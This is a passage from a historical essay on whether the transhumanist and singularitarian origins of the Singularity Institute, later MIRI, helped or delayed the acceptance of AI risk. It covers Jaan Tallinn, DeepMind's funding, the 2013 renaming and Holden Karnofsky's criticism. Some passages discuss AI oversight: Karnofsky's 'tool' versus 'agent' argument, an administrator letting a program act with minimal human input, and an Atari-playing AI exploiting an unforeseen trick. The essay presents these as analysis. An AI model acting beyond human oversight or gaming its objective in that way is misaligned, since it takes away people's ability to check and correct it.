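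Krueger's account can't settle the matter alone. He is a campaigner, he was writing about ten years after the events, and he knew only the part of the field with the most reason to look down on Russell's methods. Researchers in planning or robotics may have reacted differently. The "old-fashioned" label may also have been an honest judgement. Deep learning had just beaten older methods at tasks they had struggled with for decades, so its practitioners could reasonably doubt whether Russell knew where AI was heading. Krueger also could not easily have heard from the people most central to the stigma claim, who decided early on to avoid the subject and so never discussed it with him.

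## Would anyone else have carried the warning?

Defenders of the singularitarians reply that a reputation trap can't deter people who have no academic reputation to lose. In the 2000s, work on AI risk led to few publications and no professorships. On this view, only people who didn't care what academics thought of them would have spent a decade on it.

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, like Good, warned long before 2000 that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but none of the three founded an organisation to deal with the danger.

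Yudkowsky and the Atkinses carried the warning through some discouraging years. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute began developing its own programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and bright programmers. A young academic with that record would probably have changed subject. Still, their persistence matters here only if it brought in people who would not otherwise have taken up AI risk.

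### From a blog to Cambridge

Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is the best-documented case. In a talk to AI researchers at a conference hosted by Max Tegmark, he recalled that he "stumbled upon" Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008. At EA Global (2018), a conference of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, he said that he had learned from the blog Overcoming Bias of Good's idea that a machine could keep improving itself. Good's article had been in print for more than forty years when he found the blog, but the idea reached Tallinn, a programmer in Estonia, only through the blog.

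Tallinn met Yudkowsky in California in March 2009. After they talked for four hours, Tallinn was convinced that he should take the main argument seriously, although Yudkowsky belonged to neither industry nor academia. Tallinn attributed this to his training as a programmer. He said programmers learn to trust logic, so he judges a precise argument without regard to who makes it.

Two years later, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked Tallinn whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research (GiveWell 2011). He thought its most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem. It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it.

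Tallinn did not care where an argument came from, but he also saw that few people were like him in this. Apart from Peter Thiel, almost nobody influential was listening to the institute. He therefore decided to lend the argument his own standing, to reach people who "evaluate arguments by the reputation of the sources".

In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price. Price wrote in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that a man who had spent his career with computers believed this. According to Tallinn, Price had heard the arguments many times before, but began to take them seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential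 Risk.

Tallinn believed that Cambridge's name and the centre's eminent advisers had largely solved the reputational problem. He joked that the centre's main contribution was a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" The centre took longer to become a working institution. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, an early 2013 LessWrong post about the organisations in the field, pointed out that the centre had attracted plenty of press but still had no funding.

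Tallinn later co-founded, with Tegmark and others, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, according to the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2020). Through him, the influence of Yudkowsky's blog reached a university, a campaigning organisation and a body that advised governments.

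Both sides can use this story. Price had heard the argument and set it aside until Tallinn, who was more reputable, repeated it, as we would expect if the stigma claim were true. But Tallinn had learned the argument from Yudkowsky, and might not have raised it in the taxi he shared with Price if the institute had not existed.

### DeepMind, the Summit and Thiel's money

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, came to the subject by a slightly different route. Co-founder Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than twenty years earlier he had been a software engineer and had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. After reading it, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. He took his forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, with a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University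 College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

Legg had therefore come to the subject through Kurzweil's smooth curves, which Yudkowsky considered the wrong kind of singularity. If the Singularity Institute had never existed, Legg would probably still have read Kurzweil and gone back to university. His example also shows that a person could work on superintelligence inside academia in the 2000s, at least with a sympathetic supervisor. Marcus Hutter, who supervised the thesis, later joined DeepMind.

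The institute helped DeepMind find money. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and through that circle they reached Thiel, already the institute's largest donor. In *The end is nigh*, a *Spectator* article, Alton credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Academic disapproval was part of the company's appeal to Thiel. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the company was taking a contrarian position, and he had stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

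Tallinn followed in early 2011. He walked up to Hassabis after a conference talk, and their conversation eventually led to him investing in DeepMind and joining its board. He called this approach "invest-to-be-heard" and repeated it on a smaller scale with Vicarious, another AI start-up. He said that investing let him hang around in the companies' kitchens and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen. Luke Nosek, who represented Thiel's venture fund, pressed the same concerns at DeepMind. Tallinn thought they had got through to the team, and cited DeepMind's help in organising the conference he was addressing as evidence.

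Legg went on to lead DeepMind's work on the technical safety of advanced AI. He told job applicants how soon human-level AI might come and what risks it might pose. "A lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers," he told TIME, and he wanted to see whether applicants were comfortable thinking about it. He says Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought his forecast was pretty crazy until 2023. These job interviews are good evidence for half of the defenders' claim, because he was deliberately choosing colleagues who didn't mind ideas that the field's leaders found absurd.

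For the whole period before 2013, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* similarly describes AI safety work as closely tied to transhumanism and names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders. Both were rich enough to ignore academic opinion, whereas an ordinary grant committee would have had to ask academic reviewers.

### A textbook and a recruiting ground

The institute's ideas also reached AI students directly, through the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009. In the section on the ethics and risks of AI, Russell and Norvig consider whether the field's success might mean the end of the human race. They cite Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and report his view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while allowing for flaws in their own designs and for changes in the machine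 as it learns.

Such a citation proves that two leading researchers had read Yudkowsky and thought his work worth a student's time, at the end of the decade when the stigma was supposedly at its worst. It doesn't prove that he gave them the worry. Russell and Norvig had already ended their first edition, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Yudkowsky was 15 or 16 then, and the institute was founded five years later.

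The singularitarians' influence on how people framed the problem is easier to see. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona with no tie to the movement, criticised the whole debate about superintelligence in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He traced the debate's central distinction, between hostile and friendly machines, to Yudkowsky's 2001 paper. He thought the distinction had done some damage by leading people to treat the danger as a technical matter of programming the right goals. In his view, a superintelligence that served the market perfectly could still ruin most people. If he is right, the singularitarians passed on their blind spots with the warning, and social scientists who might have cared about the subject found little in it for them.

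LessWrong brought in more people than the institute's papers did, as the institute had intended. *The Singularity Wars* had granted that teaching rationality was a successful way to recruit, but criticised the years spent on it as a distraction from AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in 2011, replied in the comments that the focus on rationality "was quite purposeful". He explained that when the institute wrote about high technology, it wasn't finding enough people "capable of thinking about the future in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore switched to building a community around good thinking. Once enough of its members could follow the argument that human values are complicated and easy to lose, the institute began to emphasise AI again.

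The post's author had found the institute by chance in 2005, through its website, and assumed that others would do the same. After reading Muehlhauser's reply, the author agreed that the rationality work had been much better at bringing in good people. Muehlhauser added that many useful people did come through the writings about AI, "but not enough of them".

Muehlhauser was defending his own organisation's strategy, and he had joined after the events he described. But he had no reason to invent the failure that the strategy was meant to fix. The institute itself judged that open singularitarian writing had attracted too many of the wrong people and too few of the right ones, which weakens the case that singularitarian origins helped. Essays about probability and self-deception worked better, and someone could have written them without hoping that humans would become godlike. However, the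 only known author who wrote such essays to recruit people to AI risk did have that hope.

### The people who came to build

Some who listened to Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the one he had reached by then. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. In the tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many of "us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

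Altman had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had been accusing people like him of bringing about the end of the human race. "More than anyone else" is also hard to believe of a man who built no AI systems, when Hinton and others had made deep learning work. Altman's specific claims are more credible, because Alton also reports the one about DeepMind's funding, and Altman was in a position to know why he had helped to start OpenAI.

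The founders evidently passed on their hopes along with their warning. In 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for it his whole life, while Hassabis placed humanity in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Anyone who shared the founders' beliefs about superintelligence had a reason to fear it and a reason to build it first. The institute itself was founded to build it first. When Hassabis showed Tallinn a video of DeepMind's program beating an Atari game with a trick it had worked out itself, Tallinn marvelled at it as a technologist, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin.

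If Altman is even partly right, the movement's effect on acceptance is harder to judge. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, believed that colleagues had begun to worry mainly because machines were improving. A movement that helped to fund DeepMind and inspire OpenAI would then have made its warning more believable by bringing the danger closer, and it should not get credit for that.

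### Who might have come anyway

The lines of influence all start from people who entered the field, which weakens them as evidence. When one organisation does nearly all the recruiting for a subject, nearly all the recruits will name it as the reason they are there. Their testimony can be honest and still not show who would have recruited them, or somebody like them, if that organisation had not existed.

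Some scientists came to worry about AI without the institute's help. Turing, Wiener and Good did so before its founders were born, and Russell and Norvig had at least raised the question by 1995. Eric Horvitz commissioned the AAAI panel without a singularitarian employer or donor, although he took the topic partly from Good and Vinge. Other cases were less independent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a famous warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Wired* in April 2000, three months before the institute began, but he dated his unease to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil.

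Thiel had advised Tallinn that there was no point in trying to interest other wealthy people. Tallinn tried anyway, and said in *Jaan Tallinn*, a Manifold podcast interview, that he had talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so" with very little to show for it. He said the two who did take an interest, Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had done so "completely independently of me".

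Even funders who came to AI risk independently of Tallinn had links to the movement. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, by the transhumanist Bostrom, in 2014. Moskovitz gave his money through effective altruism, and Alton calls Yudkowsky a key influence on the founders of effective altruism. It is hard to find anyone who put money or a career into AI risk before about 2014 whose interest can't be traced to some part of the transhumanist world, though often to Kurzweil, Vinge or Bostrom rather than to the institute.

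This pattern is the best evidence the defenders have. It supports the case for transhumanism in general more than the case for Yudkowsky's organisation, which the others could perhaps have replaced. It also doesn't explain why nobody else took up the subject. Mainstream scientists may have stayed away because only dreamers cared about such a distant prospect, or because the dreamers had already made the subject look silly. The long silence before 2000 supports the first explanation, since there was no institute yet to put anyone off. But machines could do very little for most of that time, so we can't infer from it what scientists would have done in the 2000s and 2010s as the machines improved.

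Outsiders may not have been the only people who could take the risk. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, considered which scholars use unconventional methods. They hypothesised that scholars at prestigious institutions would use them more, because high status protects scholars if colleagues think their work worthless. The hypothesis was about methods, but the same reasoning applies to an unconventional subject such as AI risk. A professor with a secure post and a famous name had nearly as much freedom as Yudkowsky to say strange things. Rees, already one of Britain's most honoured scientists when he helped to found the Cambridge centre, used that freedom. On this account, a reputation trap holds back people in the middle, who still have careers to make, and without outsiders the field would have had to wait for someone at the top to care.

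### What sociologists would expect

A theory from the sociology of science deals directly with how such efforts begin and succeed. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied organised attempts to change what scholars in a field think or work on, when the change is contentious by the field's existing standards. People working on AI risk knew the theory. By 2014 Muehlhauser was interviewing Scott Frickel about it for the institute's website, and Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, set out its four propositions:

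1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when its members have places where they can stay in contact with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

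Critics of the singularitarian origins can cite the theory in support, since it gives eminent people a large role. But that role is most directly in starting a movement, and AI risk looks like an exception. In 2000 the leaders of AI had no complaint of this kind, and the movement started without them.

The proposition could still hold if an intellectual movement inside the universities began only in the early 2010s, when Price, Rees, Russell and other established scholars took up AI risk. It would then have emerged much as Frickel and Gross would expect. The early institute was trying to build a mind and hardly tried to change what computer scientists studied, so the twelve years before the scholars arrived could count as a kind of prehistory. The defenders can accept this and add that Tallinn, who recruited Price, came out of that earlier period.

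The singularitarians had a mixed record on the conditions for success. They found money, but no academic jobs and little prestige. They built an excellent recruiting ground in LessWrong, though its readers were mostly not AI researchers. They did worst on the fourth condition. People who build vision systems and robots worry about whether their programs work, and talk of a singularity had nothing to do with that. Tallinn gave the same diagnosis in his talk to AI researchers. He said that organisations working on existential risk should write code and design formal models to show that their ideas were more than the "post-modernist babbling" that people often mistook them for. He was glad that the institute had recently begun to do so.

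Frickel's general view of science, however, is more favorable to them. He told Muehlhauser that many scientists wrongly believe the best new ideas drive science. In his theory, the ideas that win are those "whose champions strategically organize support" by building networks and alliances. That would explain why three warnings from men as distinguished as Turing, Wiener and Good had so little effect, and why an obscure group with a mailing list and a few donors could achieve more. The theory doesn't show how much more. Its four propositions were meant as a starting point, drawn from selected cases, and none of them can be used to work out when AI risk would have become respectable under other leadership.

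### An example with invented dates

The disagreement is largely about dates that nobody knows, and an example in which every number is invented shows how much depends on them. Suppose any group needs eight years to turn a first warning into work that researchers can use. The singularitarians start in 2000 and are ready in 2008, but stigma keeps researchers away for another seven years, so acceptance comes in 2015.

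| Imagined alternative | Work starts | Acceptance | Effect of the actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No singularitarians; scientists start unprompted, late | 2016 | 2024 | Helped by nine years |
| No singularitarians; scientists start unprompted, early | 2004 | 2012 | Delayed by three years |
| Advocates start at the same time but carry no stigma | 2000 | 2008 | Delayed by seven years |

The singularitarians do the same thing in all three rows, yet the result ranges from nine years of help to seven years of delay. Compared with scientists who would have raised the warning unprompted, the movement helps if its head start is longer than the delay its reputation causes. With a seven-year delay, the two cancel out if the scientists would have started in 2007. Anyone who argues that the movement helped is in effect assuming a later start, while anyone who argues that it delayed acceptance is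 either assuming an earlier one or comparing the movement with advocates who may never have been available.

Assuming that everyone needs eight years favors the movement, because established scientists have students, journals and grants, and might have needed only four. They could then have started in 2011, about when deep learning began its run of successes, and still matched the 2015 date. Altman's remark leads to a different correction. If the movement brought acceptance forward by nine years but also brought dangerous AI forward by five, people gained only four more years to prepare.

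The early-start row, in which scientists begin by themselves in 2004 and finish in 2012, also assumes that something stopped them in the real history. A small institute in Atlanta did not physically prevent anyone from working, so critics have to suppose that particular researchers were ready to take up AI risk in the early 2000s but held back to avoid being associated with singularitarians. Russell is an obvious candidate, because he raised the question in 1995 but did not campaign on it until 2013. In the meantime, however, he and Norvig cited Yudkowsky by name, which would be odd for someone afraid of the association.

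## Why did the Singularity Institute change its name in 2013?

By 2012 the Singularity Institute's director suspected that its name was putting researchers off, but he had no firm plan to change it until the institute sold its annual conference. The institute gave the sale as its only official reason for the new name.

### The sale of the Summit

Singularity University (2012) announced in a press release of 6 December that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name, which it had not yet chosen. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the release that the change would prevent confusion between the two organisations and that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000.

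He gave the same reason in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* and told supporters that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". On 30 January 2013 MIRI announced its new name and again explained that it had agreed to the change to avoid brand confusion. It said that staff and supporters had "positive associations" with the old name and that the new one would feel strange for a time.

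People confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. Joshua Fox wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the two had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". The university promoted new technology that might help humanity, while the institute worried about an intelligence explosion. Fox had heard the university's graduates say they were "at Singularity last week", as others might say they were at Harvard. Muehlhauser replied to Fox that, judging by the minutes, a misunderstanding had left Kurzweil on the institute's board for years, mostly without his knowledge.

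The sale also shows that the word still had commercial value. A school for executives and entrepreneurs paid for it when the institute, which wanted to hire mathematicians, was willing to give it up.

### Doubts about the word before the sale

Brand confusion can't be the whole explanation, because Muehlhauser had asked LessWrong's readers for new names months earlier, by early September 2012, in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. He told them about a potential supporter who had sent the institute's short summary of its views to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention the curves.

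Muehlhauser blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity is Near* for changing what most people understood by "singularity". He wondered how often the institute missed out on clever people as a result. A friend in Britain had told him he never used the word when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's singularity "a bit mental".

The two anecdotes describe different problems. The AI researcher mistook one argument for another, and a clearer name might have been enough to correct him. The friend's acquaintances thought the idea itself was cranky, which is closer to stigma. One reader gave a clearer example of stigma, a "prestigious academic type" who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another reader doubted that a better name would have persuaded this academic, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched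 than the singularity. All these stories are second-hand, and nobody counted how often this happened.

Some readers saw advantages in the old name because it attracted people comfortable with strange ideas about the far future. One believed that Louie Helm, by then a senior staff member, had found the institute through its name. Someone suggested leaving the name to the Summit and creating a separate organisation for AI risk, but another reader objected that the Summit brought in much of the institute's revenue.

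Muehlhauser said the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within a year. It changed its name within months, so the sale of its brand probably explains the timing. His worry about researchers helps to explain why the institute was willing to sell.

### A name that takes no side

Muehlhauser's own suggestions included "The Center for AI Safety" and "The I.J. Good Institute". Several readers liked the first. Others thought that "safety" would remind people of Hollywood films, and that "friendly" might suggest androids built for companionship. One wanted something "bland but respectable", and another recommended a name that implied advanced technical research, like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

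The institute followed this last piece of advice. When it tested names, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change. MIRI therefore picked a very general name and listed five institutions as models, including the Institute for Advanced Study, the Stanford AI Laboratory and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It did not report how many researchers it asked or what it asked them.

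This research explains why the institute chose its new name better than why it dropped the old one. A researcher who dislikes partisan names would also object to "The Center for AI Safety," which nobody would connect with transhumanism. But the institute's choice of models shows whom it wanted to resemble. Its founders had once hoped to attract science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*, and it now wanted a name that would look ordinary on an academic's CV.

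Supporters were franker than the institute about the impression the old name made. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one was glad that newcomers would no longer start with odd associations, and another said that "singularity" had always sounded like pseudoscience. A third complained that when he mentioned the institute in the pub, anyone who recognised the word thought of Kurzweil.

Fox thought the new name also removed a second tainted term, "artificial intelligence", which he believed the AI winter of the early 1990s had made taboo even among software companies. He had promoted the products of a start-up whose founder had a doctorate in computer science, and staff there did not use the phrase even among themselves. "Machine intelligence" was rarer and had no such history, so *The Singularity Wars* credits the institute with dropping "two taboo words at once".

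His experience was in selling software. Universities seem to have been less wary of the term "AI", since two of the five laboratories that the institute took as models had it in their names. Still, if Fox was even partly right, some of the old name's bad reputation came from the failures of mainstream AI researchers and would have attached to any AI organisation. He also saw a drawback in the new name, which could belong to any AI research group and did not show that this one was trying to prevent a disaster.

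### Karnofsky's criticism

Karnofsky, the institute's most thorough outside critic, barely mentioned its image. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences and considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, but he objected to the institute's argument and questioned its competence.

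Karnofsky began with the plan to build a machine that would try to maximize a "Friendly" utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is. Even if the designers believed they had proved the machine safe, and a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the proof, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that a single error in this one could be fatal.

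Karnofsky thought the institute had also overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on the answer. He believed that programmers could build very intelligent software as a tool and use it to study safety, and that encouraging them to build Friendly agents would therefore increase the danger.

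His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine better than people at everything. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before then that any theory devised in 2012 would be useless. He considered it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

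On competence, he found that the institute published little for the size of its staff, avoided projects that would test its abilities, and believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

All of this would have been just as damaging to an organisation with a duller name. GiveWell (2010) had already judged the subject separately from the institute. In a blog post, it regretted that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's dangers but doubted that the institute was a good use of donors' money.

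Karnofsky's complaint about endorsements is harder to classify. He reasoned that if the institute had argued such important claims well, more impressive people would have endorsed them. Someone who believes the stigma claim would answer that such people stayed away because of who was already associated with the institute. Muehlhauser's simpler explanation was that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at Singularity Summits he suspected that they disagreed with the institute about safety, so their support did little to persuade him. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions.

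The institute's supporters and the community around it did affect Karnofsky's view of it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He thought this reasoning was invalid, and he had been generally sceptical of the community that introduced him to the institute. This was a kind of stigma by association, but it came from how supporters argued about charity and had little to do with transhumanism.

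### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the criticism. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

The institute conceded less about tools. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer, but argued that faulty mathematics would be nearly as dangerous in a very advanced "tool" as in an "agent". A system administrator described how easily a tool becomes an agent. Once a program reliably gave the right answer, the administrator routinely let it act on that answer with as little human input as possible.

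In a longer reply, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had acquired some bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have. He still thought it better to reform the institute than to replace it, since it already had donors, staff and experience. He also acknowledged that its name had encouraged people to think its case depended on a sudden leap in machine intelligence, which was close to Karnofsky's third objection. He thought the case needed only the weaker claim that machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do what people wanted. If he was right, the name had obscured the argument even for readers who did not dislike the name.

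### The reforms of 2011 to 2013

Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, according to Timelines Wiki. He had never managed anything. He read what experts advised, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. When he called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser.

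The institute had begun some reforms earlier. An intern, Amy Willey, discovered the theft in November 2009. After the institute hired her, she helped consolidate its bank accounts so that three or four people regularly checked them. Under Muehlhauser, the institute wrote a strategic plan and began sending supporters monthly newsletters.

The institute then gave up most of its outreach. The new Center for Applied Rationality took over its rationality training in 2012, and Singularity University bought the Summit. In the December newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that after twelve years of building a movement the institute had succeeded "well enough to pivot to research". Michael Anissimov, who had promoted the institute since 2004, left as media director in January 2013. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the Summit's sale and to major changes in the institute's public communications.

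The institute's research was already changing before it took a new name. In November 2012 Yudkowsky and three others spent a week in Berkeley on a problem in mathematical logic. A formal system powerful enough to describe its own statements can't define which of them are true without contradiction, because it could then construct a version of "this sentence is false". The four showed that a system can avoid many such paradoxes by assigning statements probabilities instead of labeling them true or false. The institute cared about this because a machine that rewrites itself has to reason about its own reasoning. MIRI later listed the meeting as its first "MIRI Workshop", though nobody had chosen that name yet.

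MIRI also kept its founding ambition. It said in its announcement that its mission remained the same, and its purpose in 2013, as recorded by Timelines Wiki, still included building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

### What the new name achieved

After 2013, MIRI had much more money, did more mathematics and dealt more with academics. Most entries in the table come from the institute's newsletters and website and from Timelines Wiki. The 2009 budget comes from Karnofsky's criticism, and the Harvard talk comes from the transcript of his October 2013 meeting with MIRI.

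| | As the Singularity Institute | As MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Budget of $541,080 in 2009; $230,000 from the winter fundraiser of 2012–13 | Grants from Open Philanthropy of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020 |
| Research | More than 30 papers by December 2012; first mathematical workshop that November | Further workshops from April 2013; papers on decision theory and logical uncertainty in 2014; "Logical Induction" in 2016 |
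| Academic contacts | Well-known scientists and philosophers as Summit speakers | A talk at Harvard on the workshop's results in 2013; joint organiser of a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015 |

MIRI's funding is weak evidence that the new name helped. The winter fundraiser reached its target ten days before the institute announced the name. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky co-founded, gave its first large grant more than three years after the announcement, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum. Karnofsky had turned the institute down in 2012 for reasons that a new name could not address. Some other donors weren't looking for respectability either. Timelines Wiki reports that at least four major donors in 2013 had first found the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length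 fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and that a rise in cryptocurrency donations increased MIRI's income in 2017.

The institute changed the kind of work it did, so counting papers would not settle the matter. The December newsletter promoted a study of 257 predictions about AI, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that forecasters tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The online newsletter now carries a warning that the findings are based on an error in the data. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the old name had not prevented collaboration with a leading university.

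The name had not kept academics away altogether. Besides Chalmers, Norvig and Brooks, the Summit's speakers had included Tegmark, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. In what must have been December 2012, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA invited its staff to hear visitors "from the Singularity Institute" in its main lecture room. These contacts prove only that some academics didn't mind the name, since those who did would not have come.

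In October 2013, nine months after the change, Muehlhauser described what was working and did not mention the name. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy research did, and that it seemed to attract more capable people.

His visitors that day remained unconvinced. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he kept talking about MIRI's bad strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, and that AI researchers accepted a machine's reasoning about itself as an important topic. Amodei doubted that a system would necessarily be dangerous just because it used statistical methods whose inner workings nobody fully understood. A better name could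 not have resolved these disagreements about how to make AI safe.

By the end of 2014 Bostrom, Musk and Russell had all drawn attention to AI risk, and interest had spread far beyond MIRI. Any organisation with expertise in the subject would have found it easier to raise money and meet researchers in 2015 than in 2012, whatever its name. Isolating the effect of the name change would require comparing MIRI with a Singularity Institute that had made the same reforms but kept its old name.

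The new name probably prevented some confusion like the case Muehlhauser described, in which an AI researcher responded to Kurzweil's arguments instead of the institute's. But it could only help with people who encountered arguments about AI risk through the institute. One of Field's respondents still brought up Kurzweil more than ten years later.

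## How else did advocates separate AI risk from its origins?

Renaming the Singularity Institute was one of several attempts to separate AI risk from its origins. The earliest began in 1998, before the institute existed, when a group of transhumanists set out to make transhumanism respectable. Between 2014 and 2016, people working on AI risk stopped using the word "singularity", replaced "Friendly AI" with "alignment", and finally described the problem without referring to superintelligence or extinction.

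### The break with the Extropians

Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 with the British philosopher David Pearce. Bostrom later wrote that they wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. The association welcomed people of any politics, whereas most Extropians distrusted the state and expected free markets to deal with any problems technology caused.

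The association's founding Declaration, published in draft in 1999, also said it would be tragic if people missed out on technology's benefits because they feared it, and just as tragic "if intelligent life went extinct" through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The Extropian Principles of the early 1990s had listed "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism" among their five headings.

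The sociologist James Hughes, who became the association's secretary, made the fullest case for the break. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) warned that opponents of biotechnology were much better organised than transhumanists. He thought the Extropians' reputation as an "elitist, kooky cult" would put off the companies they needed as allies. He cited a poll of their mailing list in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

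Hughes wanted transhumanists to distance themselves from these "anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. He expected regulation to slow innovation in the short term but help it in the long term, because a reassured public would resist it less.

In early 2002 the association also voted to disown a neo-Nazi whose website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. At the same time it declared UFO cults and the Raelians, who believe that extraterrestrials created humanity, unacceptable to transhumanists.

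The break with the Extropians was only partial. Max More and other leading Extropians contributed to the Declaration, and Hughes reported that the Extropy Institute, their organisation, became an affiliate of the association after a "tense initial reception". When Hughes published his argument, the artist Natasha Vita-More objected that transhumanism had always included people from many countries and political backgrounds. The association rebranded as Humanity+ in 2008 to project a more humane image. Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, later led it.

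Hughes did not treat the singularitarians as allies in this effort. He called the singularity a "techno-Rapture" for alienated enthusiasts, and said it appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. Yudkowsky responded to an early draft in January 2002 by asking what Hughes thought the Singularity Institute was doing, "knitting sweaters?" He insisted that his group was entirely separate from the Extropians. He also denied that believers in the singularity dismissed its dangers, citing an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology on the Extropians' list in which he had been the most worried person.

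Hughes softened the passage in his March version. He conceded that belief in the singularity, unlike other millenarian beliefs, rested on "rational, scientific argument" about measurable trends, but he kept the joke about the Rapture. In a later article in the religious-studies journal *Zygon*, he still listed "Singularitarian millennialism" separately from Humanity+.

Transhumanists were therefore trying to distance themselves from singularitarians, who were trying to distance themselves from Extropians. Few outsiders could have followed these distinctions, especially since the Singularity Institute sponsored the association's conferences in 2004 and 2005.

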